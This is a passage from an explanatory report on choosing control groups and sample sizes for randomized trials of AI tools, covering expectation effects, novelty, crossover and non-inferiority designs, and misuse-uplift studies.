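A better solution is to randomize expectations as well, as Parong and colleagues did. In an AI trial, half of each group could get an enthusiastic introduction to its tool and the other half a plain one. Suppose the enthusiastic version raises expectations by 1 point on a seven-point scale and scores by 2 points. If AI users' expectations are 1.5 points higher than search users', expectations account for about 3 points of the AI's lead. This assumes that the introduction affects scores only through expectations, and that each point of expectation adds the same amount to scores with either tool.

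Boot and colleagues suggest misleading participants so that the control group expects *more* than the treatment group. If the treatment group still does better, higher expectations can't be the reason. It would be hard to persuade people that a search engine will help them more than a new chatbot, but it may be possible for a narrow task, such as finding an official form.

### Letting the novelty wear off

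A familiar search engine can't match the novelty of a chatbot, but researchers can wait for the novelty to fade. Suppose a chatbot has a lasting benefit of 8 points, and novelty adds 6 points in the first week, halving each week after that. A one-week trial would measure a benefit of 14 points. An eight-week trial would measure an average of 9.5, or 8.5 if researchers left out the first two weeks.

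Those two weeks are a run-in period, during which participants use the tools but their results don't count. If the run-in comes after assignment, each group gets used to its own tool. More people may drop out of one group than the other during those weeks, so researchers should still follow everyone they assigned.

The run-in can also come before assignment, with everyone using the AI. Anyone who quits during the run-in leaves before the groups exist, which keeps the groups comparable. But the control group then loses a tool it has grown used to, which may cause more resentment than never having had it. Its members also keep whatever they learned from the AI.

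Users may also get better at using a tool as its novelty fades. One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial writes for METR that many participants may be slow to learn how best to use AI, so such trials might underestimate its real-world effect. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed similarly expected little benefit for complete novices, who might succeed at the same task after six months of learning about AI. If novelty fades as fast as skill grows, the measured benefit will look constant even though its cause has changed. Training everyone to a set standard before the trial would leave less to learn during it, so any decline in the benefit would more likely reflect fading novelty.

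In Hong and colleagues' trial, the LLM group's confidence may have fallen because the novelty wore off. The researchers instead attribute the fall to the limits of the LLMs, which often gave wrong details on the harder tasks. Both explanations could be true, since people may stop being impressed by a tool because they have discovered its faults.

A long run-in isn't always appropriate. Some people use a chatbot only once, for example to contest a parking fine, and we would learn little about them from a trial that discards early results.

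### Whether expectations belong in the estimate

Researchers disagree about whether to remove the effect of expectations. Daniel Simons, one of Boot's co-authors, argues that researchers need to know what causes an improvement before they recommend a therapy, change a curriculum or encourage older people to buy brain-training games. If belief alone produces the gain, a cheaper product that people believe in just as much might work equally well.

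Others regard belief as part of how an intervention works. Masurovsky raises the possibility, without trying to settle it, that people need to believe in training to be motivated enough to benefit from it. Parong and colleagues suggest that trainers could deliberately use expectations to increase the benefit. But in their own study, the effect of expectations was no longer significant when they retested people after revealing the deception. People may similarly lose a gain that depends on an exaggerated view of AI once they learn what it can really do.

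Green and colleagues point out that studies of how an intervention works and studies of how well it works in practice have different goals and so need different methods. By that reasoning, the effect of participants' expectations can belong in one trial's estimate but not in another's.

However, some expectations exist only because of the trial. Control participants know that they could have had the AI and missed out by chance, which isn't true of employees at a company that never bought it. A recruitment advertisement or a researcher's introduction can also create enthusiasm that users wouldn't normally feel. Even a company that wants its employees' attitudes in the estimate has good reason to remove these effects. Researchers can use neutral advertisements and introductions, and check whether participants' expectations resemble those of ordinary users. This also makes trials easier to compare,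 because expectations can differ between studies that describe the AI differently or recruit different people, as Paskov and colleagues warn.

In misuse studies, believing in the model's help could matter even if its answers are useless, because that belief may affect whether someone attempts an attack. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more people started the laboratory tasks in the LLM group than in the internet group, and either good advice or greater confidence could explain the difference. But all the volunteers had agreed to attempt the tasks and were paid by the hour, so the trial doesn't measure how many people a chatbot would encourage to try something they would otherwise have thought beyond them.

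## Choosing control groups and combining them in one trial

No single control group can separate an AI tool's effect from every effect of belief, novelty and attention, so researchers must choose the comparison they most need. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health convened an expert panel to settle similar arguments about trials of therapy, coaching and other behavioural treatments. *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019) reports the panel's unanimous view that the best control is the one that gives the clearest answer to the trial's main question.

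The panel also concluded that many disputes about control groups are really disputes about what the trial is for. If a reviewer persuades researchers to switch controls, the trial may no longer answer their question.

### Working back from the decision

A company deciding whether to buy a chatbot needs a control group that works with the company's current tools, because staff will keep those tools either way. A sham control would be of little use to the company because it would never give its staff a sham system.

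A trial that uses a waiting list as its control can be cheap. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often can't give a new tool to everybody at once, so teams that are still waiting can serve as the control group. This works best if a lottery decides the order. But waiting may change how people behave. Freedland and colleagues cite analyses of treatments for depression and social anxiety in which people on a waiting list improved less than people who simply got no treatment. An office team that expects a chatbot in three months might put off some of its work, which would make the chatbot look better than it is.

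If the staff already have last year's model and the company is considering an upgrade, the control group should use last year's model.

When a developer is deciding whether a release adds risk, the choice of control group depends on the baseline used to measure added risk. A trial may need both an internet-only group and a group with the best model already available, as in Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview.

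To test whether the content of the advice matters, or whether people would do just as well with any prompt to stop and think, researchers need to give the control group a sham or degraded assistant that looks the same as the real one.

A tougher control isn't always better. Freedland and colleagues warn that comparing an early prototype with an excellent alternative can end work on a promising idea, while a weak control in a late trial can lead people to adopt something useless. A first test of an AI tutor might therefore use a no-tool control, but a school district about to buy the tutor should want it compared with the best alternative at the same price.

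### How many people each comparison needs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a simple rule for the size of a trial with two arms:

people per arm = 16 / d²

Here d is the effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. A trial of this size has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect is as large as assumed. For 90% power, the 16 becomes 21.

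The table applies the rule to the invented trial of report writing, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Control | New model's lead | d | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 22 points | 1.1 | 14 | 18 |
| Sham AI | 19 points | 0.95 | 18 | 24 |
| Web search | 12 points | 0.6 | 45 | 59 |
| Older model | 6 points | 0.3 | 178 | 234 |

The same rule gives the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect, which is 4/√n standard deviations, where n is the number of people per arm. With ten people per arm, as in several misuse trials, that is about 1.26 standard deviations, or 25 points in this example. A trial that small would often fail to detect even the 22-point lead over no tool.

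For success rates, the rule becomes 16 × p(1 − p) / (difference)², where p is the average of the two rates. Hong and colleagues planned their eight-week laboratory trial assuming success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, for which the rule gives 72 people per arm. Their arms had 77 and 76 people, enough to detect the effect they expected. But if the true success rates for growing cells were the 68.8% and 55.3% they observed, they would have needed about 207 people per arm to detect the difference reliably.

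The rule is only as accurate as the guesses that go into it. *Sample size calculations* applies it to blood pressure studies similar enough to appear in one systematic review, and the answer ranges from 75 to 4,624 people per group depending on which results the planner uses. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would change the decision than for the effect researchers hope to find. If 4 points is the smallest gain that would make an upgrade worth its price, the trial needs 400 people per group.

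### Several controls in one trial

A trial that assigns participants to a new model, an older model or no tool can estimate how much each model helps compared with no tool, and how much the new model improves on the older one. Making those three comparisons in separate trials would take six arms instead of three, and the trials might differ in their participants, tasks or dates.

Developers of behavioural programmes use the same design. *Study protocol for a randomized controlled trial of RealConsent2.0* describes a test of an online programme that encourages young men to step in when they see risky situations involving alcohol. The researchers compare the new version with an unrelated online programme, to see whether it works, and with the original version, to see whether it is better.

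Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Researchers can guard against this by requiring stronger evidence. If they accept a 1% risk of a false positive in each comparison instead of 5%, the 16 in Lehr's rule becomes 23.5, so they need 47% more people. They can avoid recruiting the extra people by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as supporting evidence.

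The arms don't have to be the same size. In the example, comparing the two models takes 178 people per arm, but the older model's lead over no tool is a much larger 16 points. Fourteen people without a tool are enough to detect it, which brings the total from 356 to 370. The estimated lead would be uncertain by about 11 points either way, so this small group is enough to confirm that the task can show a benefit, but not to measure the benefit precisely. With 30 people without a tool, the uncertainty falls to about 8 points.

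Experts disagree about whether a trial comparing two treatments also needs an untreated group. Freedland and colleagues call one superfluous, but according to the FDA guideline on control groups, adding a placebo group strengthens the conclusions from the other comparisons. Leaving out the untreated group is reasonable if earlier trials have shown that both treatments work. Nobody has that evidence for a new model and an untried task, so the group is worth the 14 extra people.

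A small no-tool group also helps with recruitment, because volunteers have less chance of ending up in it. If people still refuse, researchers can adapt two other designs in the guideline:

- **A short period without the tool.** Some participants work without AI only at the start, perhaps for the first day of a two-week trial, and then get one of the two models. This shows whether the task can reveal a short-term benefit.
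- **Randomized withdrawal.** Everybody uses the AI for a while, and then chance decides who loses it. This suits a company deciding whether to keep paying for a tool.

Withdrawing a treatment can exaggerate its benefit. The guideline warns that patients may get worse when they stop taking a drug, even if it was no longer helping them. A programmer who has relied on an assistant for six months may be slower without it than if she had never used it. That slowdown matters to her employer, but it doesn't measure what the assistant would do for a new user.

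### Crossing "told" with "given"

Researchers can separate the effect of a tool from the effect of believing in it by using four groups, as in the balanced placebo design. The scores below come from the report-writing example.

| | Told they have no AI | Told they have AI |
|---|---|---|
| Given no AI | 50 | 53 |
| Given the new model | 67 | 72 |

The average effect of the tool is 18 points, the average effect of belief is 4 and the interaction is 2.

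All four groups contribute to both averages, so estimating them takes relatively few people. Each group needs 8/d² people, where d is the average effect in standard deviations, so 10 per group would be enough for the tool's effect and 200 for the effect of belief. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate is much noisier. It takes 32/d² people per group, where d is now the size of the interaction, or 3,200 per group for an interaction of 2 points.

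Statisticians have long argued about whether this matters. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, reports that Jerzy Neyman thought factorial designs work very well if there are no interactions, and that Frank Yates replied that researchers can't detect interactions without such designs. In trials of AI assistance, too, a factorial design is the right way to look for an interaction, but a trial of ordinary size could easily miss one, and the averages can then be misleading.

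The effects of content and label can interact strongly. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which people were more willing to act on an LLM's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source. That advantage disappeared when the researchers labelled the source. Averaging the labelled and unlabelled results would therefore give the wrong effect for both conditions.

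*Interaction between drug and placebo effects* reports a trial of a drug that reduces sleepiness, which varied both what people were told they were taking and what they were given. The drug lowered sleepiness by 12.9 points among people who thought they had a placebo. Believing they had the drug lowered it by 7.9 points among people given a placebo, but by only 3.1 among people given the drug. The total effect was therefore 16.0 points, less than the 20.8 expected from adding 12.9 and 7.9. The 3.1-point estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval from a reduction of 10.4 to an increase of 4.1), so chance could explain the gap.

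If the gap is real, a study that gave everybody a placebo would have overstated the effect of belief on people who take the drug. Most placebo studies of AI, such as those by Kosch and colleagues, have this limitation because they test only the conditions in the top row of the table.

The bottom-left group is the hardest to create, because people using a chatbot know they are using one. Drugs are easier to disguise, but a false description can fail even with them. Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel (2011), in *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response*, warn that sceptical participants, especially medical students, may wonder why anyone is telling them what they have received.

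The design is easier if participants only read advice. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes an experiment with financial advice in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community. Some participants saw correct source labels, some saw none and some saw false ones. Everybody judged all three styles, and the researchers rotated them across scenarios so that no style always appeared with the easier questions. This separates the effect of the content on people's judgments from the effect of the label, but it doesn't show how well people would do if they had to ask a tool their own questions.

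Researchers can also vary beliefs without lying by varying the chance of treatment, as Chassang and colleagues suggest. Ogawa and Onishi study how best to design such trials in *Placebo and Belief Effects*. Suppose one group of 100 people has an 80% chance of getting the new model, another group has a 20% chance, and everyone knows their own odds. This produces all four combinations of model and expectation. But comparing 80 people with 20 is less precise than comparing 50 with 50, so the trial needs about 56% more people to reach the same precision. The groups' beliefs also differ less than they would if one group were certain they had the new model and the other were certain they didn't.

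### Giving each person both tools

In a crossover trial, each participant uses both tools, in random order, on different tasks. This removes most of the variation caused by differences in ability between people. For such trials, Lehr's rule gives a total sample size of 16(1 − r)/d², where r is the correlation between a person's two scores. If r is 0.5, comparing the new model with search takes 23 people instead of 90, and comparing it with the older model takes 89 instead of 356.

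The saving depends on the first tool not affecting work with the second. Suppose the new model scores 72 and search scores 60, but people who use the model first learn something that adds 4 points to their later search scores. If half the participants use the model first, the average search score rises to 62 and the measured lead is 10 points instead of 12. A break between sessions can let fatigue wear off, but people will still remember what they learned.

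Crossover trials are therefore best for short, separate tasks that participants already know how to do, such as the management plans that doctors wrote with and without GPT-5.4. In a crossover trial of learning, each tool needs its own subject matter, because participants who learn some astronomy with the first tool will already know it when they use the second.

Participants in a crossover trial also use both tools, so they can see which is better. Someone who has just used the new model may put less effort into a session with the old one. Enck and colleagues propose a variant that could help to measure such effects, in which everybody expects to get each treatment in one of two sessions, but some people secretly get the same one twice. If people who use one model twice do better when they think they have the new one, their belief could be the reason. Practice could also explain the difference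 if people tend to guess that the second model was the new one. Enck and colleagues knew of no study that had used this design.

### When researchers hope to find no difference

Some decisions depend on showing that two tools are about equally good. A company might want to switch to a cheaper model if it does nearly as well as the current one. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the tools are similar, because the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. *How big a sample do I need?* gives the example of a researcher who compares children's vocabulary in two groups of ten families and gets a p-value of 0.23, although earlier research suggests a real effect.

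A non-inferiority trial uses a stricter test than "no significant difference." Researchers can call the cheaper model non-inferior only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a loss as large as a margin they set beforehand.

Suppose earlier trials show that the current model reliably adds at least 12 points on these reports. The margin can't exceed 12 points, and the FDA guideline says researchers usually want to preserve a substantial part of the existing benefit. Preserving half of it gives a margin of 6 points.

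| People per arm | Cheaper model's score minus current model's | 95% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | −1 | −9 to 7 | No | Not shown |
| 178 | −1 | −5 to 3 | No | Yes |
| 800 | −3 | −5 to −1 | Yes, worse | Yes |

The difference was the same in the first two trials, but only the larger trial supports the switch. In the third, the cheaper model is definitely worse, but by an amount the company had decided it could accept. To show that two models are *equivalent*, researchers need the interval to stay within the margin in both directions.

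If the models are equally good, Lehr's rule, with the margin in place of the effect, gives 178 people per arm. If the cheaper model is really 2 points worse, it is only 4 points from the margin, and the trial needs 400 per arm.

In a misuse trial, the margin is the largest increase in success that the developer considers tolerable. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone and the margin is 5 percentage points, a trial needs about 576 people per arm to rule out a larger increase, even if the model adds nothing. That is more than seven times as many as in the eight-week laboratory trial.

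Such a trial also needs evidence that it could have detected uplift. The guideline says that a study meant to show that a drug doesn't cause a certain side effect should ordinarily include another group taking a drug that does. The counterpart here would be a third group that does the same harmless laboratory task with coaching from an experienced biologist. If even coaching made no difference, the trial would be poor evidence that the model is safe.

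### Reporting what the control group did

Readers can't interpret an uplift estimate without knowing what the control group had. Developers' published accounts often leave this out. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that it is "often very difficult to know what was actually done", including whether participants had a day or a week.

*Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a set of recommendations by stroke researchers, asks for two descriptions of the control, one in the plan and one in the final report. The difference between them can matter as much as either one. For an invented trial with a search-engine control, the two descriptions might look like this:

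| | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tools allowed | Google's "Web" results and ordinary websites | As planned |
| Tools blocked | 60 chatbot sites and all AI summaries, as of 2 March 2026 | A chatbot launched on 9 March and was open to participants until 12 March |
| Training | 30 minutes on search techniques | 84 of 90 people attended |
| Time | Up to two hours per report | 80 minutes on average |
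| Actual use | Search for every report | 7 people never searched, and 5 admitted using a chatbot |

Trial reports should describe the AI group in the same detail, including the exact model version. The stroke researchers also recommend describing local conditions. In AI trials, these might include whether an employer already encouraged chatbot use, since that affects how participants work without a chatbot.

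Freedland and colleagues add that researchers should say which other controls they considered and why they rejected them. A reader can then tell whether the researchers left out a no-tool group because it would have been useless or because nobody would join it.

Three of the 16 studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews were not expected to be published at all, for security or commercial reasons. The practitioners interviewed suggested giving different audiences different levels of detail. The control group's time limit and list of permitted websites will seldom help an attacker, so researchers can usually publish these even if they keep the task secret.

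### Standard control bundles

Practitioners also proposed standard bundles of control tools for common settings, such as academic research or professional services. A bundle for office work might include a search engine with AI summaries switched off, a word processor without a writing assistant and half an hour of training. Trials that used the same bundle would be easier to compare.

Controls with the same name can differ a lot. Freedland and colleagues found that "attention-placebo" meant a health education programme in one trial and a discussion group in another. The label "Internet only" can be just as vague.

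However, a standard bundle may not match the choice that anyone actually faces. A law firm, for example, wants to compare AI with its own databases and templates, which other firms may not have. Freedland and colleagues describe the same conflict in medicine, where ordinary care is the most relevant control but varies between clinics, while a uniform control may not resemble any care that patients receive. They argue that researchers should choose a control that suits their own question, even if earlier trials used a different one.

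A trial can do both by using the firm's own tools as the main control and adding a smaller group with the standard bundle. Researchers would need to date the bundle and review it regularly, because a word processor without a writing assistant may soon be hard to find. After each revision, at least a few trials would have to include both the old and new bundles to measure how much the change affects scores.
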